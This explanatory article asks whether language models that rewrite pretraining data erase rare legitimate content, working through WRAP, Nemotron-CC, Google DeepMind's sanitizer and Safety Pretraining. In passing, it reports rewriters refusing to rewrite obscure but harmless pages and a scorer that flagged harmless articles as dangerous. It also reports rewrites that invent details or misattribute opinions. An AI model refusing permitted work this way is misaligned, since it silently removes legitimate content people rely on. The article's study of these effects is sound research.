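# Whether model-rewritten training data erases rare but legitimate content

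## What rewriting training data means and how rare content could be lost

A language model learns from a training corpus, a very large collection of documents that developers gather mostly from the public web. The largest corpora contain many trillions of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Before training, developers remove unwanted documents and duplicates. Increasingly, they also use a second language model, the rewriter, to produce a new version of each remaining document. They then train the first model, called the student model, on the new versions, with or without the original text.

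A language model is much more likely to write some things than others, so a corpus rewritten by one model may drift toward what that model usually writes. Little-known facts, minority ways of writing and odd but harmless subjects could then disappear without anyone deciding to remove them.

### Why most of a corpus is rare

Names and words in natural text follow a Zipfian distribution, in which a few items appear very often and most appear rarely. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted country names in the corpus used to train OLMo-2, a family of openly published models. China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million. Subjects much less prominent than Luxembourg, such as a village ferry or a discontinued tractor part, may appear on only a handful of pages, or on one.

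In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) call a statement that occurs exactly once in the training data a "monofact". They also use a distinction between systematic and arbitrary facts from earlier work by Kalai and Vempala. A model can work out a systematic fact, such as that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, without having seen the two numbers together. No rule implies an arbitrary fact, such as that *The Shining* came out in 1977, so a model has to read it somewhere. If rewriting removes an arbitrary fact from the only page that contains it, a model can't learn it from the rest of the corpus.

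The tail of a corpus consists of the facts, word choices, styles and topics that each occur rarely, though together they may make up much of the text. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) sorts this rare material by language, culture, specialist field and time. Its examples include African American Vernacular English, festivals in regions with little presence online, the procedural rules of lower courts, and the history of communities whose records reached the web late.

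### Why developers rewrite

One reason to rewrite training data is that good text has run short. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) write in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* that early models learned from books and Wikipedia, later ones from hundreds of gigabytes of web pages, and that the newest collections already cover most of the web that a crawler can reach. Strict quality filters shrink the supply further. Two leading web datasets discard around 90% of what they start from, according to *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), and repeating the same text in training helps less and less after about four passes. Rewriting can make a bad page usable and produce several more versions of a good one.

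Another reason to rewrite training data is to make it easier to learn from. Much of the web is badly phrased, and little of it is written as questions and answers, which is how people mostly use language models. Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) set out to fix both problems in *Rephrasing the Web*. Rewritten text has since raised benchmark scores often enough that several developers train on hundreds of billions of tokens of it.

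Privacy and safety call for a different sort of rewriting. Large stores of user-written text are not on the public web and contain private details, and some public text is both abusive and informative. The older remedy is filtering, which deletes every document that a rule or classifier flags. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rewriter, or sanitizer, that removes the private or abusive parts of a document and keeps the rest for training.

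### The pipeline, step by step

All of these methods use source-conditioned rewriting, in which a model receives a document and produces a new version of it, rather than writing from a prompt alone. The two best-known examples are Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training (WRAP), by Maini and colleagues, and Nemotron-CC, which the chipmaker NVIDIA built from the public web archive Common Crawl.

Rewriting starts with splitting documents into short passages, because rewriters handle long ones poorly. Maini and colleagues cap each example at 300 tokens because they noticed that rewriting longer ones often lost information. Su and colleagues found that longer inputs came back over-simplified, so they split documents into segments made of whole lines. They discard any single line longer than the limit, which means that some material, such as a long paragraph without a line break, is lost before any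 rewriting happens.

WRAP has four prompts: one for a paraphrase that a toddler could follow, one for a paraphrase in "high quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia", one for terse language that only a scholar would understand, and one for conversion into questions and answers. Nemotron-CC uses WRAP's Wikipedia prompt for pages with low quality scores and rewrites high-scoring pages in five formats. The limits below include the prompt.

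| Nemotron-CC format | Instruction to the rewriter | Limit in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia style | Paraphrase the text in encyclopedic English | 512 |
| Distill | Condense the text, keep key facts, technical terms, examples and reasoning, add nothing | 2,000 |
| Extract knowledge | Restate the facts in textbook prose, focus on named disciplines, disregard text without useful facts | 1,400 |
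| Knowledge list | List facts, concrete details, key concepts and important numbers | 1,000 |
| Diverse question-answer pairs | Ask up to eight questions of varied kinds and answer them | 1,000 |

The rewriter then generates its output token by token. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and the top-p setting restricts the draw to the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold. Su and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.9.

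Filters then clean up the model's rewrites. Maini and colleagues strip openings such as "Here's a paraphrase" and discard outputs they cannot repair. Su and colleagues remove incomplete answers, stray formatting and anything under 50 tokens. Neither set of filters compares the rewrite with its source, so a fluent rewrite missing half the facts would pass.

The last step is mixing, or training on rewritten and original text together. Maini and colleagues used equal parts in WRAP because they wanted the student model to cope with the typos and clumsy grammar that a rewriter removes. Nemotron-CC contains 4.4 trillion tokens of original text and 1.9 trillion of rewritten text. Its question-answer pairs follow the segment they came from, so that format keeps the source wording. *DataOrchestra* (2026) describes a variant that leaves good passages unchanged and rewrites only the others.

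### One page through a rewriter

In a hypothetical example, a developer runs a page of local history through a sanitizer whose only purpose is to remove private information.

| Original text | Rewritten text | Did the purpose call for the change? |
|---|---|---|
| The Strathmorrow ferry stopped running on 14 March 1931. | The Strathmorrow ferry ceased operating in 1931. | No |
| My granda aye said the wee boat wisnae fit for a coo. | My grandfather always said the small boat was not fit for a cow. | No |
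| Ferry keeper 1902–1911: Alec Baird | Alec Baird kept the ferry from 1902 to 1911. | No, but nothing is lost |
| Ferry keeper 1911–1914: Ishbel Munro | (no counterpart) | No |
| Ferry keeper 1914–1931: Tam Reid | Tam Reid kept it from 1914 to 1931. | No, but nothing is lost |
| Corrections to Jean Reid, 01632 960417. | Please send corrections to the site's editor. | Yes |

Every sentence on the right is true, but the only trace of Ishbel Munro is a three-year gap that few readers would notice. *AFCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, describes similar omissions in rewritten encyclopedia articles. The rewriting removed names that matter little to the article and rows of tables and lists, and it shortened dates to the year.

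Everything on the page except the contact line is legitimate content, meaning material that the stated purpose of the rewriting gives no reason to remove. What counts as damage depends on that purpose. If the developer had used WRAP's Wikipedia prompt, the standard English in the second row would be intended, but Munro's disappearance would still be an accident. The strictest rule is in one of Jiang and colleagues' privacy prompts, which requires a sentence with nothing private in it to be returned completely unchanged.

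The page loses facts (Munro, and the day and month of the closure) and it loses forms of language ("aye", "wee", "wisnae"). The second row shows how separate these are, since the grandfather's opinion of the boat survives in full. Topics and viewpoints can go missing too, though that shows less clearly on a single page. In a sample rewrite that Maini and colleagues print, a food blogger who writes "I LOVE tomatoes", but leaves them off the burger because they get in the way of other flavors, turns into a neutral note that tomatoes are optional and may overpower the rest. A person's taste has become general advice. (The rewrite also supplies a cooking time that the printed original does not contain.)

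This example doesn't show how rewriting affects the student model, which might never have learned Munro's name from a single mention. If the developer mixes in original text, the name is still there to learn. The example also doesn't show whether the developer chose badly. Training on the original page would have kept Munro's name, but also Jean Reid's phone number. A filter that deletes every page with a phone number would have removed all mention of the ferry.

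### Why a rewriter might drop the unusual

The most direct cause of loss is selection. A prompt such as "paraphrase this" does not list the facts to keep, so the rewriter selects them, and Wang and colleagues expect it to favor prominent names and main events. Condensing a text always leaves something out. A quota of questions can too, since eight questions cannot cover a segment with thirty facts. Developers also do some of the selecting. The "extract knowledge" prompt in Nemotron-CC names fields from law to agricultural science as its focus, but not sport or cookery.

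Wording also drifts because the rewriter tends to produce common words. "Wee" and "small" both fit the meaning of the ferry page, but "small" is far more common in the rewriter's training data, and an instruction to write like an encyclopedia makes it even more likely. Each replacement is harmless alone, but together they shift the whole corpus toward the same wording. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) therefore treats the faithfulness of each rewrite and the preservation of the corpus's overall distribution as separate matters. Repeating the process over generations of models also risks model collapse, a progressive loss of quality and variety.

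Sampling settings can eliminate a word that the rewriter would otherwise keep some of the time. In a made-up example, a rewriter processing sentences that contain "wee" gives "small" a probability of 0.8 and "wee" 0.2. Plain sampling would keep "wee" in about 200 of every 1,000 sentences. Temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities to 0.64 and 0.04, which rescale to about 0.94 and 0.06, so "wee" survives in about 60 sentences. If top-p is then applied at 0.9, "small" exceeds the threshold by itself, so the software discards "wee" before drawing and it survives in none of the 1,000.

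*Lost in Sampling* (Awad, Conde and colleagues, 2026) describes other cut-offs that work in a similar way. Top-k keeps the *k* most likely tokens, and min-p keeps those with at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability. A word made of several tokens has to pass the cut-off at each token. This makes rare words more likely to be lost, because the software that divides text into tokens tends to break unfamiliar names and dialect spellings into many pieces.

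A rewriting model's own training also affects what it writes. Developers usually pick an instruction-tuned model, which has had extra training in following requests, often based on people's preferences between competing answers. Awad and colleagues point out that annotators like familiar-sounding text, so this training rewards a model for producing more of it. Badhe and colleagues describe the result as a generic style that suppresses specific but rare details.

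Finally, the rewriter may not understand a page, or may refuse to rewrite it. To save money, developers use fairly small models (7 billion parameters in WRAP's main setup, 12 billion in Nemotron-CC) because they reason that paraphrasing doesn't require much knowledge. But the model still has to know enough to recognize that "coo" here means a cow and not the sound a pigeon makes. Badhe and colleagues list dialects and the histories of indigenous peoples among the things that models garble, and add that safety training can make a model refuse obscure but harmless requests. When a rewriter refuses to rewrite a page, the whole page is missing from the rewritten corpus.

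### What the source document holds in place

There is a good argument that much of this worry applies to models that write training text from a prompt alone, rather than to rewriters. Such a model has to supply the variety itself, and it keeps returning to the patterns most common in its own training data. A rewriter gets variety from its source documents. Jiang and colleagues argue that output tied to real documents inherits their diversity, and Maini and colleagues make the same argument about the web, where a million pages about different things should yield a million rewrites about different things. The source also helps preserve individual words. In a rewrite, "Munro" is already in the prompt, and a language model is far more likely to copy a name from its prompt than to produce it unaided, so a real rewrite may give rare words higher probabilities than the "wee" example suggests.

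The argument is strongest for between-text diversity, which is how much the documents in a corpus differ from one another. After rewriting, the ferry page is still about a ferry and still unlike any other page in the corpus. The argument is weaker for within-text diversity, the variety of wording inside one document, because the same rewriter's habits affect every sentence. It gives little reason to expect a table row to survive, since the rewrite can leave out Ishbel Munro and still stay on its subject. Su and colleagues did not check their Nemotron-CC rewrites for fidelity to the source, and they name loss of content diversity as a risk that needs more work.

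## Google DeepMind's rewriting of private and toxic text

Jiang and colleagues developed Generative Data Refinement at Google DeepMind, and their study is the most direct published case for sanitizing training text by rewriting it. They tried the method on identity numbers, source code, records of invented companies and posts from the message board 4chan, and they checked some of what the rewrites had lost.

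Rewriting a whole training corpus takes, in the worst case, about a third as much computation as training a model on the same text, though developers can reuse the rewritten text for later models.

### The formal aim

For each document *x*, the rewriter produces a new version *y*. A test *h*(*y*) equals 1 if the new version meets the criterion, such as containing no private information, and 0 if it doesn't. A distance Δ(*x*, *y*) measures how much the new version differs from the original. The goal is for every new version to pass the test while keeping the distance as small as possible.

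A rewriter that met this goal would do very little harm to rare content. If the phone number is the only private thing on the ferry page, the closest acceptable version changes only that number and keeps both Ishbel Munro and "wisnae".

In practice, the rewriter is an ordinary language model with a prompt, and no step of the process computes Δ or searches for a version closer to the source. Jiang and colleagues don't choose a formula for Δ or report how far the rewrites in their experiments moved from their sources. The choice of formula would matter. If Δ counted changed characters, deleting Munro's name would be a smaller change than putting the grandfather's remark into standard English, although only the deletion removes a fact.

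### Numbers that only look private

The privacy test compared the rewriter with the September 2024 version of a commercial detection service. The service runs a separate detector for each category of private information, most of which match character patterns and telltale words. Developers typically use a service like this to flag documents for deletion, so it is a fair stand-in for filtering.

The test contained more than 20,000 sentences covering 108 categories, such as passport numbers and Canadian driver's licenses. A program generated identifiers in the correct format, including the check digits, and Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote sentences to put them in. All-digit identifiers also appeared in harmless sentences. For example, the number 130596315 appears once as a Taiwanese passport number and once as the volume in liters of a lake on Mars. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did the rewriting, using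 a single prompt for all 108 categories.

Recall is the share of private strings that a method flagged or replaced. The rewriter's recall was 0.99 and the detector's was 0.53. Jiang and colleagues measured precision, the share of flagged or replaced strings that were private, only for the numeric categories. The rewriter's precision was 0.80 and the detector's was 0.52.

A precision of 0.80 here means that the rewriter changed roughly one harmless number in four, even though its prompt included an instruction, partly in capital letters, to leave such sentences alone. The numeric categories have one harmless sentence for every private one. Out of 100 private numbers, the rewriter replaced about 99. If those 99 are 80% of all its replacements, it made about 124 in total, and about 25 of them replaced harmless numbers. This estimate is rough because the published figures are averages over categories.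 The same calculation for the detector gives about one in two.

The harmless numbers in this test are unusually hard to tell from private ones, since each is a valid identifier with its punctuation removed. The error rate on ordinary population figures and prices is probably much lower. But ordinary text contains many more harmless numbers than private ones, which lowers precision. With nine harmless numbers for every private one and the same error rates, the rewriter's precision would drop to about 0.31.

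These errors matter for rare content because a long exact number is a typical arbitrary fact. The model is prompted to use an obviously fake replacement of the same length, such as 12345. Rewriting a census figure this way leaves a false statement in the text, whereas deleting it would leave a gap.

The scoring covered only the number, so a rewriter that kept the number but tidied up the slang around it would have received full marks. The examples that Jiang and colleagues print are reassuring on this point, because the rewriter kept words like "Dang" and "Dude".

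Smaller rewriters caught nearly as many private strings as Gemini Pro 1.5 but changed many more harmless ones. Adding worked examples to the prompt could increase these unnecessary changes. When every example contained something private, precision began to fall after two examples for Gemini Pro 1.5 and after eight for the much smaller Gemini Flash 8B. The fall reversed when half of the examples showed sentences that needed no change.

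Fine-tuning fixed the problem more thoroughly. After further training on 10,000 generated sentences, Flash 8B beat Gemini Pro 1.5 on both recall and precision. But the training and test sentences came from much the same process, so it is hard to know how well the fix would work on letters or forum posts.

### Source code

Code is a demanding test of whether a rewriter changes only what it must, because one altered word can stop a program from running. Jiang and colleagues had experts mark every line that contained private data, such as passwords and access tokens, in 479 open-source repositories totaling 1.2 million lines. The rewriter received one line at a time.

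Both methods flagged most of the repositories where the experts had found something private. The detector also flagged many that the experts had cleared, and deleting those would have discarded a lot of usable code. On individual lines, the rewriter agreed well with the experts about what was private, while the detector missed many private ones.

Many of the rewriter's false positives were harmless because it had only swapped one placeholder for another. In some cases the rewriter was right and the experts had missed something. The damaging errors replaced a variable with fixed text, which the prompt forbids in capital letters. In one, the expression `UIDevice.bk_uuid` became a made-up identifier in quotation marks, so the program would send the same identifier from every device. Jiang and colleagues describe such errors as relatively rare and note that static analysis, the automatic checking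 of code without running it, can catch them in many languages. Prose has no comparable check, so if a rewriter changes a date in a local history, the sentence still reads normally.

Measuring agreement with expert labels can miss damage when the labels are wrong, and at least one of the changes that count as successes looks like damage too. In a reference to a programming library, the rewriter replaced the library's public key token, which the experts had marked as private. Such tokens are public by design. Programs on Microsoft's .NET platform use them to identify a library's publisher, and a fake one could prevent the library from loading.

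### Ten thousand invented companies

Jiang and colleagues also tested what a student model learns from sanitized text, which the previous two tests did not measure. They had an earlier Gemini model invent 10,000 companies, each with a name, a description, a current chief executive and an incoming one. They treated the incoming chief executive as private and everything else as public. They then turned the records into questions and answers and fine-tuned small Gemini models on three versions of this data.

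This is the study's best test of rare facts because the companies don't exist, so a student model cannot have learned about them anywhere else.

| Training data | Accuracy on public facts | Accuracy on private facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Records redacted by the detector | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Records rewritten by the model | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The detector blanked out people's names whether they were public or not, and the student model learned nothing. Deleting every record that contained something private would have had the same result, because every company has an incoming chief executive. Rewriting's accuracy of 0.25 is a large gain over either option, but it is still a loss of about 22% of the correct answers available from the original records, all of them about facts that the rewriter had no reason to change. Developers often cannot use private data in its original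 form, and in those cases rewriting preserved nearly four-fifths of what could have been learned. They can usually use ordinary web pages as they are, so the loss relative to the originals matters more there.

Jiang and colleagues call the two accuracies comparable and don't explain the gap. One cause may be that the rewriter altered public names. In one of their printed examples, it turned "Anantara Consulting" into "Anantara-Consulting". Chance could also explain some of the gap, since they report one figure for each model and no range over repeated training runs.

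The comparison with the detector somewhat favored the rewriter, whose prompt explained that the current chief executive was public and the next one private. The detector had no way of knowing this. The original records also had labeled fields, so a short script could have removed the incoming chief executives and kept every public fact. A language model would be most useful on ordinary prose, which has no labeled fields, but this experiment doesn't test that.

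The rewriter also replaced private names with invented ones. In one answer, it changed the name of Anantara Consulting's incoming chief executive from Samuel Chen to Isabella Rodriguez. A student model trained on this data will not reveal Chen's appointment, but it may well state that Rodriguez was appointed. This is harmless here because the company doesn't exist, but the same prompt would add false appointments to the corpus if it were used on text about real companies.

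### Rewriting 4chan

For toxic text, Jiang and colleagues used /pol/, a section of 4chan notorious for racist and sexist abuse. They sampled 100,000 discussions and took one message and one reply from each. They prompted Gemini Pro 1.5 to make the text neutral and inoffensive, keep as much detail as possible and preserve its "colloquial flavor".

Rewriting lowered the posts' mean toxicity score from 0.19 to 0.13, as measured by Perspective, an automatic scoring service for toxic language. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues also had Gemini Pro 1.5 write 100,000 short conversations from a prompt alone, and those scored 0.14.

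The printed examples also show changes to inoffensive text. One poster writes that the best electric motors "do not hold a candle to diesel" in torque, but might in another few years. Nothing in that message is offensive, so under the formal aim the model should have left it unchanged. In the rewritten version, electric motors currently produce less torque but the technology "is improving rapidly". The rewrite drops the idiom and turns a tentative remark about the future into a claim about current progress.

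Another example misreports an opinion. In the original, a poster accuses someone of wanting to be overrun by foreigners and to see the national identity destroyed. In the rewrite, the poster says that person seems concerned about immigration, which attributes the accuser's view to the accused. The scornful reply now begins with an expression of understanding. People hold legitimate opinions on every side of immigration, and a student model trained on this exchange would learn the wrong one for the person addressed.

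A handful of examples can't show how often this happens, and Jiang and colleagues chose fairly mild posts to print. They have some evidence that a human style survived. They used Gemini Pro 1.5 to judge whether replies came from an AI. Replies from a Gemini Flash 8B model escaped detection 4% of the time before it trained on the rewritten posts and 31% afterward. The rewritten posts must therefore have kept much that doesn't sound like a language model. It is harder to tell how much they lost, because there are no figures for a model trained on the original posts.

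### A quiz written by the rewriter

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the rewritten posts kept their information by asking the fine-tuned Flash 8B model 5,000 questions about facts in the original posts. The model answered 92% correctly.

The rewriter also wrote the quiz questions. Its prompt for the 4chan posts called for one response with a list of the true facts in the posts, a question and answer for each fact, and a clean version of the posts that preserved the listed facts. The quiz therefore covers only facts that the rewriter had listed and been instructed to keep.

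Suppose a post mentions both the Grand Slam menu at Denny's, an American restaurant chain, and the last keeper of the Strathmorrow ferry. If the rewriter lists only the fact about Denny's, the quiz will cover only Denny's, and the clean version can omit the ferry keeper without lowering the score. A student model could answer every question correctly even if the rewriter had removed every mention of a ferry keeper from the corpus.

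The request for *true* facts probably makes this worse. A language model can check a claim about Denny's against what it learned in training, but it has nothing to check a claim about the ferry keeper against. It is therefore more likely to leave an obscure truth off the list than a familiar one.

Many of the questions also seem to be about common knowledge. The published samples include questions about whether recreational marijuana is legal in California, whether the weather there is generally considered good, and which restaurant has the Grand Slam menu. Some don't match their source. One poster predicts that mining companies would move their operations to Africa if a tax came back, but the quiz's answer to where such companies operate is "Africa". According to an online summary of the study by Jiang and colleagues, the model scored 88% before training on any of the posts. If that is right,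 it could answer about 4,400 of the 5,000 questions beforehand, and training raised the total by only about 200.

Even those 200 don't show what was lost in rewriting, because no model trained on the original posts was tested on the quiz. In a fairer test, people or a separate model would write the questions from the original posts without seeing the rewrites. The test would then compare a student model trained on the original posts with one trained on the rewrites. It would also need plenty of questions that the untrained model gets wrong.

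### Why average similarity misses the tail

Jiang and colleagues also used the 4chan posts to test the argument that rewrites inherit the variety of their sources. They took 10,000 texts each from the original posts, the rewritten posts and conversations that Gemini had written from a prompt alone. They compared the texts in pairs with ROUGE-2, a score based on shared two-word sequences that runs from 0 (none shared) to 1 (all shared).

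The average repetition score was 0.0037 for the original posts, 0.0038 for the rewritten ones and 0.012 for the conversations, which were written from a prompt alone. The conversations were about three times as repetitive as the original posts, while the rewritten posts were hardly more repetitive. This is good evidence that a source document constrains its rewrite. If the rewriter had used the same few stock phrases for every post, the rewritten posts' average would have been closer to 0.012.

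But an average over pairs is a poor measure of what happens to rare texts. A set of 10,000 texts has 49,995,000 pairs (10,000 × 9,999 / 2). If 50 of the texts are unusual, the other 9,950 form 49,496,275 pairs among themselves. Only the remaining 498,725 pairs, about 1% of the total, include at least one unusual text.

In the extreme case, the unusual texts share no two-word sequence with any other text, so every pair that includes one scores 0. If the rewriter makes all 50 of them as ordinary as the rest, those pairs rise to the ordinary level and the average goes up by about 1%, from 0.0037 to 0.00374. That still rounds to 0.0037, so the published figure stays the same even though every unusual text has disappeared.

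The small rise that Jiang and colleagues found, from 0.0037 to 0.0038, is consistent with a larger loss. Under the same assumption, the average would rise this much if about 130 unusual texts in every 10,000 had become ordinary. Even more could have vanished if unusual texts overlap a little with others, as they usually do. But the rise doesn't show that any vanished, because a few polite phrases scattered through many posts could raise the average just as much.

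The other measure in the study used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings close together, so a larger average distance between embeddings suggests more variety. The average distance was 1 for the original posts and 1.1 for the rewritten ones, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that rewriting slightly increased diversity.

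The conversations written from a prompt alone scored 0.99 on average distance, almost the same as the real posts. But when Jiang and colleagues plotted the embeddings, those conversations formed several dense clusters, which they interpret as mode collapse, where a model repeatedly produces the same few kinds of output. In their data, then, the average distance barely reflected a loss of variety much larger than the disappearance of 50 unusual posts.

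Both measures compare each text with other texts, not with its own source, so neither can detect when a rewrite drops a fact from a post. Finding that loss requires counting the facts in each source and in its rewrite.

### When a rare phrase identifies a person

Privacy is sometimes a reason for a sanitizer to remove rare content. A hospital record without a name may still mention a diagnosis that only one patient at the hospital has had, and anyone who knows about that patient's illness can find the record.

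Lison and Anderson (2025), in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, studied a simple way to exploit this. An attacker takes phrases from an anonymized document and searches for them in the original collection. The attack succeeds if fewer than *k* documents contain all the phrases, which means a single document when *k* is 2. The phrases don't have to be rare individually, since three fairly common ones may occur together in only one document.

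Phrases that appear in only one document are very common. Lison and Anderson indexed 13,759 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and found 58.3 million distinct phrases of one to eight words. Among these, 60% of the single words and 93% of the eight-word phrases appeared in only one judgment. A rule that removed everything unique to one document would therefore remove most of the vocabulary.

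They then took 252 judgments and 250 Wikipedia biographies, removed names and other identifiers with a standard tool, and had a small language model rewrite the results. When prompted only to rewrite the text and keep its meaning, the model kept about 60% of the identifying phrases in the judgments and about 49% of those in the biographies word for word. In one worked example, it changed many common phrases unnecessarily but left 22 of the 30 rare ones unchanged.

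This result is poor for privacy but fairly encouraging for rare content, because the rewriter did not seem to single out rare wording for replacement. It still removed 40 to 50% of the distinctive phrases without instructions to target them. Some of those removals are no loss, since a unique phrase can still say something commonplace. For example, the list of rare phrases for one judgment includes "and received prison sentences ranging".

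When Lison and Anderson gave the model a list of phrases to change, it removed nearly all of them but also changed some of the meaning. A conviction for "battery and robbery" became one for "assault and theft", which are different crimes. A prisoner whom the authorities had considered "particularly depraved" was now described as showing "extreme insensitivity". When the model could not rephrase a name, it blanked the name out. The biographies changed most because many of their rare phrases were names. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same meaning, they fell from 0.99 under plain rewriting to 0.73 under the strictest version of the targeted method. The judgments fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, so this sort of score is not very sensitive to changes such as robbery becoming theft.

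Even the targeted rewrites were not fully anonymous. When Lison and Anderson compared embeddings instead of phrases, the original document was nearly always the closest match to its rewrite. In a separate test on the judgments, they had to blank out about half the words to prevent such a match, which left the text barely readable. This attack requires the full original documents, which few attackers have, but it shows that a rewrite that keeps a document's unusual content can be traced by that content.

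Lison and Anderson therefore count the removal of rare terms as a privacy benefit in itself. A developer who agrees has to count less content as legitimate. Hiding Ishbel Munro's name on a public page about a ferry would achieve little, since anyone can already search for the page. But Generative Data Refinement is meant to make text such as private messages usable, and there a detail that occurs once may identify the writer. The method's prompts target recognizable items such as license numbers and access tokens, and would probably leave a rare diagnosis in place. Jiang and colleagues leave to future work the private information that a reader could infer indirectly from one or more documents.

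Differential privacy, an older approach, makes the conflict mathematically exact. It adds noise so that including or excluding one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of *e*<sup>ε</sup>. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.11. A student model trained under this guarantee can hardly learn a fact that only one person wrote down, even a harmless one, because it must behave almost the same whether or not it saw that person's text. Jiang and colleagues object that the noise strips out useful information, and that the guarantee does not stop the model from learning a secret that many people mention, such as the size of a company's unreleased model in hundreds of internal emails.

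## Rewriting harmful web text instead of deleting it

Jiang and colleagues prompted their rewriter to make 4chan posts inoffensive while keeping as much detail as possible. Pratyush Maini, who also led the work on WRAP, had a more ambitious aim in *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). He and his co-authors wanted a model to learn about subjects such as lynching and the Holocaust from text that explains what was wrong with them, so their rewriter had to add warnings and explanations as well as remove harmful wording. It produced more than 100 billion tokens of new text, which they released as the SafeWeb dataset.

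### From a safety score to a new document

Maini and colleagues started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages that an automatic filter had selected as educational. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score a sample of web pages from 0 (safe for everyone) to 5 (highly unsafe). They trained a lightweight classifier on examples scored this way and gave the same scoring instructions to a second model, Qwen 2.5-7B. Each document in the full corpus received the higher of the classifier's and Qwen's scores.

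| Score | Examples from the scoring instructions | What happened to the document |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe | Stayed as it was |
| 1 to 3 | Mild swearing, brief mentions of religious or political beliefs, medical advice without a disclaimer, non-graphic sexual content, moderate violence | Became a text that explains the risks |
| 4 and 5 | Slurs aimed at people, detailed references to illegal activities, hate speech, graphic sexual content | Became a harmful request with a refusal, and then a moral lesson |

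The middle band is very wide, and taking the higher score makes it wider. Maini and colleagues accepted some false alarms because they wanted to catch as many unsafe pages as possible. They chose Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to do the rewriting but rejected it as a scorer because it flagged danger almost everywhere. For example, it gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorized sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation.

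The software picked one of 12 prompts at random for each page. Maini and colleagues print seven of the prompts, which are used to rewrite a page for middle-school children as a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script, a TED-style talk, a conversation between parent and child, a conversation between friends, or a YouTube Kids video. Most of the seven include instructions to keep all the main ideas, explain why any sensitive idea is sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context.

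It is hard to keep every idea while making every sentence safe for a twelve-year-old. Early prompts produced sanitized summaries that skipped important details, and Maini and colleagues found that asking for a teacher's script kept more of them. They judged this by comparing outputs and asking GPT-4o what was missing. They don't publish a count of the facts the final prompts preserve.

The prompt for pages scored 4 or 5 instructs the model to write a conversation in which a user requests something harmful based on the page and an assistant declines and explains why. It includes no instruction to keep the page's facts. Another prompt instructs the model to turn that conversation into an educational article that focuses on the ethical principle. The article can therefore follow both prompts while keeping little of what the page reported.

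### A postcard from Duluth

One printed example begins with a page from an online picture archive. The caption describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with two of the Black victims still hanging and the third on the ground. It adds that postcards of lynchings were popular souvenirs in the United States. The rest of the page is a picture count and an invitation to sign in and comment.

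In the rewritten version, a child asks about an old postcard of people hanging from trees. The parent replies that it is a very sad picture from a time when some people did hurtful things to others, often because of racism and a lack of respect for people who are different. Maini and colleagues print only the opening of this conversation, so some of the missing details may appear later in it.

| | Original text | Opening of the rewritten text |
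|---|---|---|
| Place and date | Duluth, Minnesota, 1920 | This country, a long time ago |
| Victims | Three Black people | "Some people" |
| Scene | Two hanging, one on the ground | People hanging from trees |
| Souvenir trade | Postcards of lynchings were popular | No mention |
| Cause | No mention | Racism and lack of respect |
| Stance | No comment | Sorrow and disapproval |
| Voice | Archive caption | Parent comforting a child |

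The rewriter made up the trees. The caption doesn't mention any, and the mob in Duluth used a light pole. Most people picture trees when they think of a lynching, so the rewriter probably filled a gap with the most typical detail.

The rewrite does add something useful, since the original never mentions racism. A student model could learn from it what a lynching was and that it was wrong. It could not learn from this opening that one took place in Duluth. The sentence about souvenirs is a loss of another kind, because the plain fact that people bought these cards is more damning than anything the parent says. (Losing the invitation to comment costs nothing.)

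*Text Detoxification* (2025), which proposes a way to train models to rewrite offensive text, likewise reports that the rewrites in public datasets of toxic text often depart from the original stance.

### Deletion made the model less safe

To compare rewriting with deletion, Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the corpus. They gave each model the usual training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on grade-school math problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests the model complied with after the math fine-tuning.

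| Training data | Attack success rate | Average of nine benchmarks | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original text | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| Pages scored 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | not given | not given |
| The same, plus refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |

A model trained only on safe pages complied with more harmful requests than one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never read about harm doesn't learn how to respond to it. Adding rewritten pages lowered the compliance rate below that of a model trained on the original text, and adding refusals and moral lessons lowered it further. The rate fell to about 8% when they also put a warning marker in unsafe training text and used SafeBeam, a text generation method that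 avoids continuations likely to lead to the marker.

Developers therefore have a safety reason to rewrite harmful text rather than delete it, whatever rewriting does to rare content. The benchmark averages hardly differ between the two methods, so they give little reason to prefer either.

### Two conflicting results on factual knowledge

Maini and colleagues argue that training only on safe pages risks a significant loss of factual knowledge, and that rewriting the unsafe pages avoids it. Their scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, don't support this. Deleting the unsafe pages lowered the score by 0.6 points, and adding the rewritten pages lowered it by another 1.6. The benchmark average rose because of gains on other tests, such as math and commonsense reasoning.

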